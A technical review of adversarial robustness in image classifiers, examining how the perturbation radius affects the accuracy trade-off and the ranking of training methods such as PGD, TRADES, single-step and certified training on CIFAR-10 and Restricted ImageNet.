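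These are worst cases, and photographs may be much easier. Another of their theorems shows that for classes known only to be separated, even standard accuracy can require an exponentially large network. Yet networks of ordinary size classify photographs very well, so real classes must have helpful structure beyond separation. It is unknown whether that structure helps robustness as much as it helps accuracy.

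In at least one setting, a small radius can reduce the number of training examples needed for robustness. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) shows that, for many separated distributions, the expected robust error of any linear learning method is at least of order d/n, where d is the dimension of the data and n is the number of training examples. The standard error can fall as 1/n, so robustness can need about d times as many examples. But when the radius is much smaller than the gap between classes, the paper's algorithm achieves a robust error of order 1/n as well. Restricted ImageNet seems to fit this case, since its measured separation is 36 times the radius. But the result covers only linear classifiers, and the measured separation may overstate the gap between the classes.

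Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier with that of the most robust one, for two classes with no gap between them and no restriction on the classifier's shape. The robust boundary lies within a constant times the perturbation radius ε of the accurate boundary if the accurate boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. Measured by this distance, the loss of accuracy from requiring robustness therefore vanishes as ε shrinks.

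Their bound doesn't translate directly into percentage points, because a small shift of the boundary affects many images if many lie near it. The guarantee for finite samples also requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, a number with over 42,000 digits for 64×64 colour images at a radius of 0.005. Morris and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, flexible classifiers face no large unavoidable loss at small enough radii, but their theorem can't predict the result of training on 257,748 photographs.

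### What robust networks give up in practice

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the accuracy loss across 186 robust models from RobustBench by subtracting the standard accuracy of a non-robust reference from that of each robust model. One reference was the best result for the dataset on Papers with Code, a site that collects published benchmark results. Another was a non-robust network with the same architecture. Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 models, but 94 of them were matched only to a related network, so the table uses the other 90.

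| Dataset and radius | Robust models | Mean loss against the best reference | Mean loss against the same architecture | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.9 points | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 4.0 points | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 points | 14.0 points | 10 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points | 30 |

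Comparing robust models with the best reference exaggerates how much accuracy they lose by being robust. On ImageNet, that reference is CoCa, a 2022 model with 91.0% accuracy, trained on billions of images from outside ImageNet. Robust models are rarely trained on that much data. *VanillaBench* also gives 91.0% as the best result without extra data, apparently because of a wrong label on the leaderboard.

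The comparison by architecture is fairer, but Bunzel overstates it when he writes that it isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the training data and recipes also differ. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 used additional data, and the ImageNet references come from older recipes that have since been improved. Both differences probably make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

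The averages also include models from as far back as 2018, so they describe past practice, not a necessary loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust models have an average standard accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98. On ImageNet the figures are 77.9% and 73.1%. If more robustness always meant less accuracy, the most robust models should be the least accurate. Better data, larger networks and better training have raised robustness and accuracy together.

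Like RobustBench, *VanillaBench* doesn't cover Restricted ImageNet. The three-point loss of accuracy measured by Yang and colleagues is smaller than all the average losses in the table, but it can't be attributed to the small radius alone, because the dataset has only nine broad classes. Tsipras and colleagues varied the radius on a single dataset, CIFAR-10, so their results are better evidence that a small radius reduces the loss of accuracy.

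### Synthetic images and gentler training

The largest recent gains on CIFAR-10 come from training on images generated by a diffusion model. This model learns from the ordinary training set and produces millions of new examples, so no further photographs are needed. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) collected results for different amounts of synthetic data in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 8/255, and all accuracies are in per cent.

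| Network | Synthetic images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62 | 55.27 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35 | 71.31 |

The network and the length of training change from row to row, so the gains can't all be attributed to synthetic data. In an ImageNet comparison at 4/255 that kept the architecture fixed, adding four million synthetic images raised standard accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4% and robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3%.

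Huang and colleagues then trained the classifier to make its internal features resemble those of the diffusion model. This raised standard accuracy to 89.18% and robust accuracy to 57.71% for the first network in the table, still without synthetic images. Much of the usual loss on CIFAR-10 was evidently avoidable, but some remains. Bunzel lists 96.0% accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training, 3.6 points above the robust version trained on 20 million synthetic images.

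Tsipras and colleagues found earlier that adversarial training could improve standard accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when the set was larger. They took this as a sign that more data would not remove the trade-off, but their training sets were no larger than the original datasets. Standard training may need fewer images to reach its best accuracy, and robust training may need millions more to match that accuracy.

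Some of the lost accuracy may come from attacking every training image at full strength. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified CIFAR-10 training images that a network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Reducing the training perturbations for these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255 raised standard accuracy and hardly affected robust accuracy. Doing the same for the other images made the network much less robust. A likely reason is that the network could not have withstood a full-strength attack on the fragile images anyway, so training on them at 8/255 distorted the decision boundary and added little robustness.

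Yang and colleagues had also blamed training, especially the large gap between results on training and test images. They added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, with TRADES at β = 3, standard accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. They didn't try dropout on Restricted ImageNet.

Better training can't remove every limit at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues used networks of many sizes, trained on up to 100 million synthetic images, to predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. This ceiling is close to their estimate for people, who also misjudge some of the attacked images. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics cards. On Restricted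 ImageNet at 0.005, the remaining errors are more likely to come from the networks and their training than from the radius.

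## How the radius changes the ranking of training methods

As the perturbation radius shrinks towards zero, the differences between most methods of robust training must disappear. A perturbed training image becomes the same as the original, so adversarial training turns into standard training. The TRADES penalty also vanishes, because a prediction can't change if the image doesn't. A benchmark with a very small radius may therefore compare methods that hardly differ at that radius, and its ranking may not hold at a larger one. The radius at which this becomes a problem depends on the dataset and the methods.

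### One dataset, several radii

Tsipras and colleagues varied the radius and the make-up of the training batches while keeping the dataset and network fixed. At each radius they trained one network on perturbed images only, and another on batches in which half the images were unmodified. They tested each network at its training radius. The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, were:

| ℓ∞ radius | Standard accuracy, half-and-half | Standard accuracy, fully adversarial | Robust accuracy, half-and-half | Robust accuracy, fully adversarial |
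|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.13 | 89.64 | 69.10 | 69.92 |
| 4/255 | 88.27 | 86.54 | 55.60 | 57.79 |
| 8/255 | 84.72 | 79.57 | 37.56 | 41.93 |

Fully adversarial training has the higher robust accuracy at all three radii, and its lead grows with the radius, from 0.8 points to 2.2 and then 4.4. Each accuracy is measured on 10,000 test images, so its standard error from sampling is about 0.5 points. Sampling error could easily explain the lead at 2/255, but not the much larger lead at 8/255.

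The loss in standard accuracy grows even faster, from 0.5 points to 5.2. Fully adversarial training has the higher average of standard and robust accuracy at 2/255 and 4/255, but half-and-half training has the higher average at 8/255. The averages differ by less than half a point at each radius, so this reversal is weak evidence by itself. It does show that the choice of measure matters more at a large radius, where standard and robust accuracy are further apart.

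The pattern is similar under the ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10, fully adversarial training leads in robust accuracy by 0.8 points at a radius of 20/255, 1.4 at 80/255 and 5.3 at 320/255. The results on MNIST under the ℓ∞ norm are less regular. At a radius of 0.1, half-and-half training leads with 95.29%, compared with 95.05% for fully adversarial training. The difference is 24 images, about what one would expect from sampling alone. Fully adversarial training leads by 2.1 points at 0.2, but by only 0.4 at 0.3.

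Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found a sharper contrast in *CTBENCH*. They trained a small convolutional network with ordinary PGD training and with EDAC, a variant that adds an extra gradient step to improve robustness on new images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on three datasets, including TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 64×64 images.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | PGD training | EDAC |
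|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 33.16% | 33.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 72.41% | 72.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.93% | 42.48% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.95% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.83% | 95.02% |

The two methods differ by at most 0.02 points at the smaller radii, but EDAC leads by 6.5 points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Someone who tested only at 2/255 would reasonably conclude that the extra gradient step was useless. The TinyImageNet test is the closest of the five to Restricted ImageNet, since its radius of 1/255 is about 0.004 and its images are 64×64, the size Yang and colleagues used. But TinyImageNet has many narrow classes, so the tie there doesn't prove that the methods would also tie on Restricted ImageNet.

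### Adversarial training and TRADES on Restricted ImageNet

Yang and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, including adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training. They also tested locally linear regularization and gradient regularization, which both try to smooth the loss around each image. Gradient regularization does this by penalizing the squared length of the loss gradient. The table gives percentages under ten-step PGD, at a radius of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet.

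| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | Restricted ImageNet, standard | Restricted ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularization | 80.74 | 21.32 | 88.51 | 62.14 |
| Locally linear regularization | 91.44 | 22.05 | 93.44 | 52.62 |
| Robust self-training, weight 2 | 83.87 | 41.75 | 91.14 | 81.41 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 90.33 | 82.25 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 92.27 | 79.90 |
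| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 90.75 | 82.28 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 88.92 | 82.13 |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES with β = 6 has higher standard accuracy than adversarial training, and its robust accuracy is five points higher. On Restricted ImageNet, its standard accuracy is lower and its robust accuracy is about the same. Raising β from 3 to 6 adds two points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on Restricted ImageNet it only lowers standard accuracy.

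The difference between 82.25% and 82.13% comes to about 12 of the 10,150 test images. The standard error of either score is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 10,150) ≈ 0.0038

or about 0.4 percentage points. Both networks faced the same test images, which makes the error of the difference smaller than it would be for separate samples. If the two networks disagreed on 5% of the images, for example, it would be about 0.2 points. The observed gap of 0.12 points is still well within that range, so the result is a tie.

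Yang and colleagues trained each network once, so their scores are subject to variation from the random seed as well as sampling error. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of images, so changing it changes the score somewhat. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a standard deviation of 0.2 points at 8/255 across five seeds for ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. If the variation on Restricted ImageNet is similar, it alone could reverse the order of adversarial training and the two better versions of TRADES.

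For TRADES, the seed can matter much more. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* describes two CIFAR-100 networks trained with β = 3 and identical settings except for the seed. Ten-step PGD gave them robust accuracies of 24.4% and 28.7%, but AutoAttack gave 20.3% and 10.4%, so the network that looked better under PGD was much less robust. With batches of 128 images and a high learning rate, this overestimation appeared in all ten runs at β = 3 and in one of ten at β = 6.

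Yang and colleagues repeated their tests with a stronger attack, which takes 20 steps towards each wrong label in turn. On CIFAR-10, the lead of TRADES with β = 6 fell from 5.1 points to 3.9. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES scored 81.90% and adversarial training 81.91%, a difference of one image. These results make a large hidden weakness in either network less likely, but they can't rule out gradient masking, because the stronger attack also uses gradients.

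The same check reversed the order of the two smoothing methods on CIFAR-10. Locally linear regularization was slightly ahead under PGD, but its accuracy fell to 14.58% under the stronger attack, compared with 19.15% for gradient regularization. The ranking of methods can therefore change with the attack even when the radius stays the same.

On Restricted ImageNet, a model that always answers "dog" scores 58.1%. Gradient regularization scores 62.14%, only four points above this floor, and locally linear regularization scores below it. As a share of the possible gain over each dataset's floor, gradient regularization does slightly worse on Restricted ImageNet (0.10) than on CIFAR-10 (0.13), although its raw score on CIFAR-10 is only 21.32%.

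At a radius of 0.005, gradient regularization is still 20 points behind adversarial training, which is a little surprising because it ought to work best at small radii. Any smooth loss is nearly linear over a short enough distance. If the loss were exactly linear throughout the ball, an attacker could raise it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so a small gradient would be enough for robustness.

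One possible reason is that 0.005 isn't small relative to how sharply these networks' outputs change. Yang and colleagues searched the ball around each test image for the largest change in a network's output per unit of ℓ∞ distance. For networks with standard training, this maximum averaged about 76 times as large on Restricted ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, while the radius was only six times smaller. A badly chosen penalty weight could also explain the poor score.

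The radius may not be the only reason adversarial training and TRADES change order between the two experiments, which also differ in the photographs, the number and breadth of the classes, and the image size. Yang and colleagues trained a wide 40-layer network for 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for 70 epochs on Restricted ImageNet, using different optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates).

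In their MNIST experiments, using a larger network was enough to reverse the ranking at a fixed radius of 0.1. The small network had 97.21% robust accuracy with adversarial training and 93.68% with TRADES at β = 6, while the larger network had 98.03% and 98.73%. Under TRADES, the small network also had only 97.5% accuracy on its unmodified training images, so it was probably too small to satisfy the stronger penalty. Isolating the effect of the radius on Restricted ImageNet would require training the same ResNet-50 with both methods at several radii, such as 0.005, 0.015 and 0.03.

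### Single-step training

The obvious way to make adversarial training faster is to replace the PGD steps with one large step:

δ = ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

Single-step adversarial training needs one pass to find the perturbation and another to update the weights. Researchers long considered it useless against PGD, but Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast Is Better Than Free* that it could work if each step began at a random point in the ball. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and attacked them with 50-step PGD from ten starting points.

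| Training attack | Step size | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Single-step training took about 12 minutes and PGD training 69. The two rows with zero robust accuracy are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes fairly robust at first, then loses all its robustness against PGD within a short stretch of training.

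Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one such collapse at a radius of 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had learned to resist that attack but not stronger ones, so testing with the training attack alone would have shown a sudden improvement.

They then trained networks with several methods at every whole-number radius from 1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, using five seeds and testing each network at its training radius. Up to 6/255, all the methods had almost the same robust accuracy. Beyond that, single-step training from the original image collapsed. With a random starting point, single-step training worked up to 9/255, but its robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Two-step PGD failed at larger radii, as did "free" training, a fast method that uses each backward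 pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. On SVHN, the methods had almost the same robust accuracy only up to 4/255.

In a CIFAR-10 benchmark at 6/255, single-step training would rank as high as ten-step PGD training and would be preferable for its speed. At 10/255, the same method gives no robustness. Stopping training just before robustness collapses preserves some of it, but still less than ten-step PGD training provides. At 16/255, single-step training with a random start and early stopping reached 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

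The collapse depends on the radius because the gradient can change more within a larger ball. If the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball, one signed step of length ε finds the worst perturbation exactly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its ball, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the network that collapsed at 8/255, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

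The same reasoning led them to a different account of why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it helped because the training images then covered the whole ball instead of only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that it merely makes the average perturbation shorter. Two experiments support them:

- They forced every PGD perturbation in training out to a corner of the ball, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.
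- They took single steps of 7/255 from the original image, without any randomness. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for full steps of 8/255.

If the gradient's change of direction causes the collapse, penalizing that change should prevent it. Single-step training with such a penalty did not collapse, even at 32/255. The penalty made training take about three times as long, which cancels much of the time saved by using a single step.

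The radius at which the collapse starts varies greatly between datasets. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues trained at a radius of 0.3 (76.5 grey levels) and reached a robust accuracy of 88.77% with a single step from a random point and 89.90% with PGD. They also calculated robustness exactly for small networks at a radius of 0.1, and found 96.8% for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. A weak attack therefore can't explain the MNIST result, at least at 0.1.

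On the full ImageNet, they compared single-step training with free training at two radii:

| ℓ∞ radius | Single step, standard | Free, standard | Single step, robust | Free, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.90% | 64.37% | 43.43% | 43.28% |
| 4/255 | 55.45% | 60.42% | 30.18% | 31.08% |

Single-step training has higher robust accuracy than free training at 2/255 and lower robust accuracy at 4/255. With 50,000 test images, each score has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, so the gap at 2/255 is too small to be meaningful. The gap at 4/255 is about three times the standard error of a difference between separate samples. It is safer to describe these results as a tie at 2/255 and a small lead for free training at 4/255 than as a true reversal. Free training also has higher standard accuracy at both radii, but it took 52 hours, compared with 12 for single-step training.

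Single-step training didn't collapse in either ImageNet experiment, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed this at both radii even without a random start. At 6/255, they saw training collapse after three epochs with a random start but not without one, the opposite of their results on CIFAR-10. They didn't repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds because of the computation required, so the difference at 6/255 may be due to chance.

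The usual Restricted ImageNet radius of 0.005, or 1.275 grey levels, is well below every radius at which these experiments found a collapse. Single-step training should therefore work on Restricted ImageNet, despite the size of the images. The corners of the ball around a 224×224 photograph are 1.94 away in ℓ2 distance, compared with 1.30 on CIFAR-10 at 6/255, but single-step training worked on ImageNet at 4/255, where the distance is 6.1. It would have greatly reduced the amount of computation, which Tsipras and colleagues were trying to do. Because the collapses occurred only at larger radii, a test at 0.005 probably can't distinguish a training method that would soon fail as the radius grows from one that wouldn't.

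### Certified training at 2/255 and 8/255

Certified training aims to produce models whose robustness can be proved by a verifier, a program that checks all images within the perturbation radius at once. For each wrong class, the verifier computes an upper bound on that class's score minus the correct class's score. If all these bounds are negative, no perturbation within the radius can change the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

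The simplest bounds come from interval bound propagation (IBP), which follows the lowest and highest possible value of each unit through the network. Suppose a pixel value x can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, two units both pass it on unchanged, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP treats the two inputs as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This overestimate builds up from layer to layer, and a network trained with IBP has to keep the ranges narrow, which makes it less accurate.

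CROWN-IBP reduces the slack by replacing some of the intervals with linear bounds, which account for how units depend on the same inputs. Tighter bounds approximate the worst-case loss more accurately, so one would expect training with them to produce better networks. Mao and colleagues compared both methods with newer ones on CIFAR-10, using the same network and verifier for all of them and tuning each method's settings.

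| Method | 2/255, standard | 2/255, certified | 8/255, standard | 8/255, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

The tighter bounds of CROWN-IBP give a certified accuracy 1.1 points higher than IBP's at 2/255 but 2.7 points lower at 8/255. The lead at 2/255 is small enough to doubt on 10,000 images, but earlier published results have the same reversal. In those results, CROWN-IBP reached 53.97% against IBP's 52.85% at 2/255, and 33.38% against 34.97% at 8/255. CROWN-IBP was also ahead by 2.3 points on TinyImageNet at 1/255. On MNIST, the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other at radii of both 0.1 and 0.3.

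Tighter bounds can train worse networks, and Mao and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes this to the resulting loss, which is less smooth and can jump when the weights change slightly. Gradient descent then has trouble minimizing the loss, however accurate it is. This doesn't by itself explain why the disadvantage appears at 8/255 and not at 2/255. A plausible guess is that more units can switch between on and off in a larger ball, so linear bounds need more corrections there, and each possible switch makes the loss rougher.

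The newer methods in the table accept bounds that are sometimes too optimistic during training and leave the proof to the verifier afterwards. SABR uses PGD to find a damaging perturbation and applies IBP only to a small box around it. MTL-IBP mixes the PGD loss and the IBP loss:

loss = (1 − τ) · PGD loss + τ · IBP loss

MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8.4 points higher than plain IBP's at 2/255, but only 0.1 points higher at 8/255. PGD training and EDAC showed the opposite pattern, with similar results at 2/255 and very different ones at 8/255. Differences between methods therefore don't always grow with the radius. In certified training they shrink, perhaps because a network needs such heavy IBP training to be provably robust at 8/255 that refinements such as MTL-IBP add little.

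The methods themselves also differ slightly between the two radii. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 only, SABR also shrinks the intervals inside the network, and MTL-IBP searches for perturbations in a larger ball than the one used in the test. Researchers evidently adapt their methods to the usual radii, so results at a radius between them could differ again.

The radius also changes how certified and adversarial training compare in accuracy under attack. At 2/255, PGD training reaches 72.41% and MTL-IBP 67.69%. At 8/255 they are tied, at 35.93% and 36.02%, but PGD training has a standard accuracy of 78.71% and MTL-IBP only 54.28%. EDAC is well ahead of both under attack. PGD training does much better with larger networks, as in the experiments of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, so the tie is probably specific to this small network.

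Tuning affected the scores as much as the choice between some methods did. Mao and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of plain IBP at 2/255 from a published 52.85% to 55.99%, which is more than the gap between IBP and CROWN-IBP at either radius. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from the published 10.4 points to 8.4. Researchers usually tune a new method more than the older ones they compare it with, and a change in ranking between two radii may partly reflect which radius they tuned for.

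### Training at one radius and testing at another

Almost all these experiments test a network at its training radius. The ranking of networks can also change when researchers test them at other radii without retraining, and a few papers that use Restricted ImageNet deliberately train and test at different radii.

*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* trains networks at 0.005 and tests them at 0.025. The proposed method replaces PGD during training with a small recurrent network, which reads the gradient for each pixel value and decides how far to move it. The recurrent network has only 120 parameters and learns alongside the classifier. The results on Restricted ImageNet, in per cent, were:

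| Training method | Standard accuracy | 10-step PGD | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 91.43 | 8.50 | 4.88 |
| TRADES | 72.51 | 6.96 | 4.80 |
| Adversarial training, learned attack | 90.28 | 10.13 | 6.04 |
| TRADES, learned attack | 73.84 | 9.76 | 5.79 |

None of these networks is usefully robust at 0.025, since all of them do far worse than giving every image the same label. The paper reports an improvement of two to three percentage points from the learned attack under various attacks. Under 100-step PGD, the improvement is only about one point, or 100 to 120 images. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the few images that are hardest to attack and gives little information about the rest.

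On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training and TRADES are level under 100-step PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, TRADES is five points ahead against the strongest attack in the same paper. This agrees with the results of Yang and colleagues, but again the radius isn't the only difference. TRADES also lost 25 points of standard accuracy during its two epochs of robust training on Restricted ImageNet, and two epochs may have been too few for either method even if the radii had matched.

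Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, set the training radius for Restricted ImageNet to 8/255, the same as for CIFAR-10 and more than six times the usual 0.005. A network that withstands every change within a large ball also withstands every change within a smaller one, but training at a large radius may fail on some images and distort the classifier in the process.

Cheng and colleagues illustrated this with two classes of points that a straight line can separate, with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training at a radius of 1 found nearly the best line. At a radius of 4, no line could satisfy all the points, and training gave up on some of them and settled on a much worse line. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks at three radii and tested all of them at 0.01:

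| Training radius | Robust accuracy at 0.01, training images | Robust accuracy at 0.01, test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 69.79% |
| 0.02 | 99.99% | 69.06% |
| 0.03 | 99.16% | 66.04% |

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, training at three times the test radius lowers robust accuracy on new images by 3.7 points, although robust accuracy on the training images remains above 99%. The drop therefore comes mostly from robustness generalizing less well to new images, not from a failure to fit the training images. If Restricted ImageNet behaves similarly, a method trained at 8/255 would be at a disadvantage against one trained at 0.005 when both are tested at 0.005. The size of that disadvantage is hard to estimate, because 8/255 is about six times 0.005 and the CIFAR-10 experiment stops at a ratio of three.

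Customized adversarial training gives each image its own radius, which starts at zero and grows by 0.005 whenever the attack fails, up to 8/255. It also softens the target label as the radius grows, so that the network needn't be fully confident about a heavily perturbed image. The usual radius on Restricted ImageNet is 0.005, a single increment, so a method tuned in this way would have almost nothing to adjust there. The paper that proposes the method refers readers to its appendix for the Restricted ImageNet result, but the appendix contains only proofs.

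The method's CIFAR-10 results are also reason for caution. Cheng and colleagues reported 73.38% robust accuracy at 8/255 under PGD, but the same network had only 61.88% under another attack. A second version, which included that attack's loss in training, had over 71% under both. Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues needed far more training data to reach 74% under AutoAttack. Cheng and colleagues also noted that accuracy hardly fell as they raised the test radius towards 0.07, more than twice the largest radius in training. This is a common sign of gradient masking, so the method may rank first more because of the attacks used than because of the training.

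## Measuring robustness over a range of radii

Two networks can have the same robust accuracy at a radius of 0.005 even if one fails at 0.006 and the other withstands attacks up to 0.03. A robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the perturbation radius, shows the difference. Running PGD separately at many radii takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use a different kind of attack to draw the curve.

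### The smallest perturbation for each image

PGD takes a radius as given and looks for any misclassified image within it. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image. Let d(x) be the norm of that perturbation, with d(x) = 0 if the network gets image x wrong without an attack. The robustness curve is then

ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε

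One distance per image is enough for the whole curve. Suppose that two networks have these ℓ∞ distances on five images:

| Image | Network A | Network B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Counting the distances above each radius gives the curves:

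| Radius | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.008 | 60% | 60% |
| 4/255 (0.0157) | 0% | 60% |
| 8/255 (0.0314) | 0% | 20% |

Network A looks much better than network B at the usual Restricted ImageNet radius and much worse at the usual ImageNet radius. Their curves meet at 0.008, and B's is higher from 0.010 until it also reaches zero at 0.040.

The area under a curve equals the average distance, because each image counts toward the curve at every radius below its distance. The averages are 0.0104 for A and 0.0172 for B. Carlini and colleagues listed the average or median distance as a common alternative to worst-case loss for defining robustness.

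Because a real attack may miss the smallest perturbation, a measured curve lies on or above the true one.

### The advice to report curves

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) used the idea before it had this name. The paper defines an "error curve", the probability that an attack of a given size succeeds, and takes the median distance to be the attack size at which the error reaches 50%.

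Carlini and colleagues included such a curve in their 2019 checklist for testing defences. They wanted the horizontal axis to extend until attacks succeed on every image. The curve then also tests the attack, because success must rise with the radius and accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing at high distortion. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, every image can become the same grey, and the network must give that grey image a single label. True robust accuracy on Restricted ImageNet therefore can't exceed 58.1%, the share of dog images, and a higher measured score would prove that the attack had failed.

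*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) introduced the name "robustness curve", although it plots error instead of accuracy, so its curves rise. One of its examples is the artificial problem that Tsipras and colleagues used to prove a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With the values from the earlier example (p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d), the classifier that averages the weak features starts at 99.9% accuracy. This falls to 95% at a radius of about 0.45η, to 50% at η and to 0.1% at 2η. The classifier that uses only x₁ stays at 95% until the radius reaches 1, so the curves cross at about 0.45η.

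Göpfert and colleagues also proved that changing the norm only stretches or compresses a linear classifier's curve. For example, the averaging classifier's ℓ2 curve is its ℓ∞ curve stretched by a factor of √d. If the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the curve. When they placed every point at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabolic decision boundary, the ℓ2 curve jumped from no errors to all errors at radius 1, while the ℓ∞ curve rose in steps.

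*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends two plots, one of accuracy against the perturbation radius and one of accuracy against the strength of the attack, such as its number of iterations. For the single-step attack, it finds the smallest radius that succeeds on each image by a coarse search followed by a binary search. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports results for 32 attacks on networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It concludes that it is important to choose the range of perturbation sizes carefully when measuring whether robustness to one type of attack carries over to another.

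Few researchers took this advice at first. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) surveyed 22 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single radius, five for a few radii, and five for a wide range. Three of the last five were about randomized smoothing, a defence that produces a guaranteed radius for each image anyway.

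Risse and colleagues then compared published CIFAR-10 networks, all with the same small architecture. They reported errors, which correspond to these robust accuracies:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Provable defence of Wong and Kolter | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
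| Margin regularization for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the five methods at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust ones at 8/255. It trails the last method by only one point at 8/255, but the reversal against the provable defence is far too large to be a sampling error. This may be partly because 8/255 is well beyond the radius some of these networks were trained for. For instance, the network that combines margin regularization with adversarial training was trained at 2/255.

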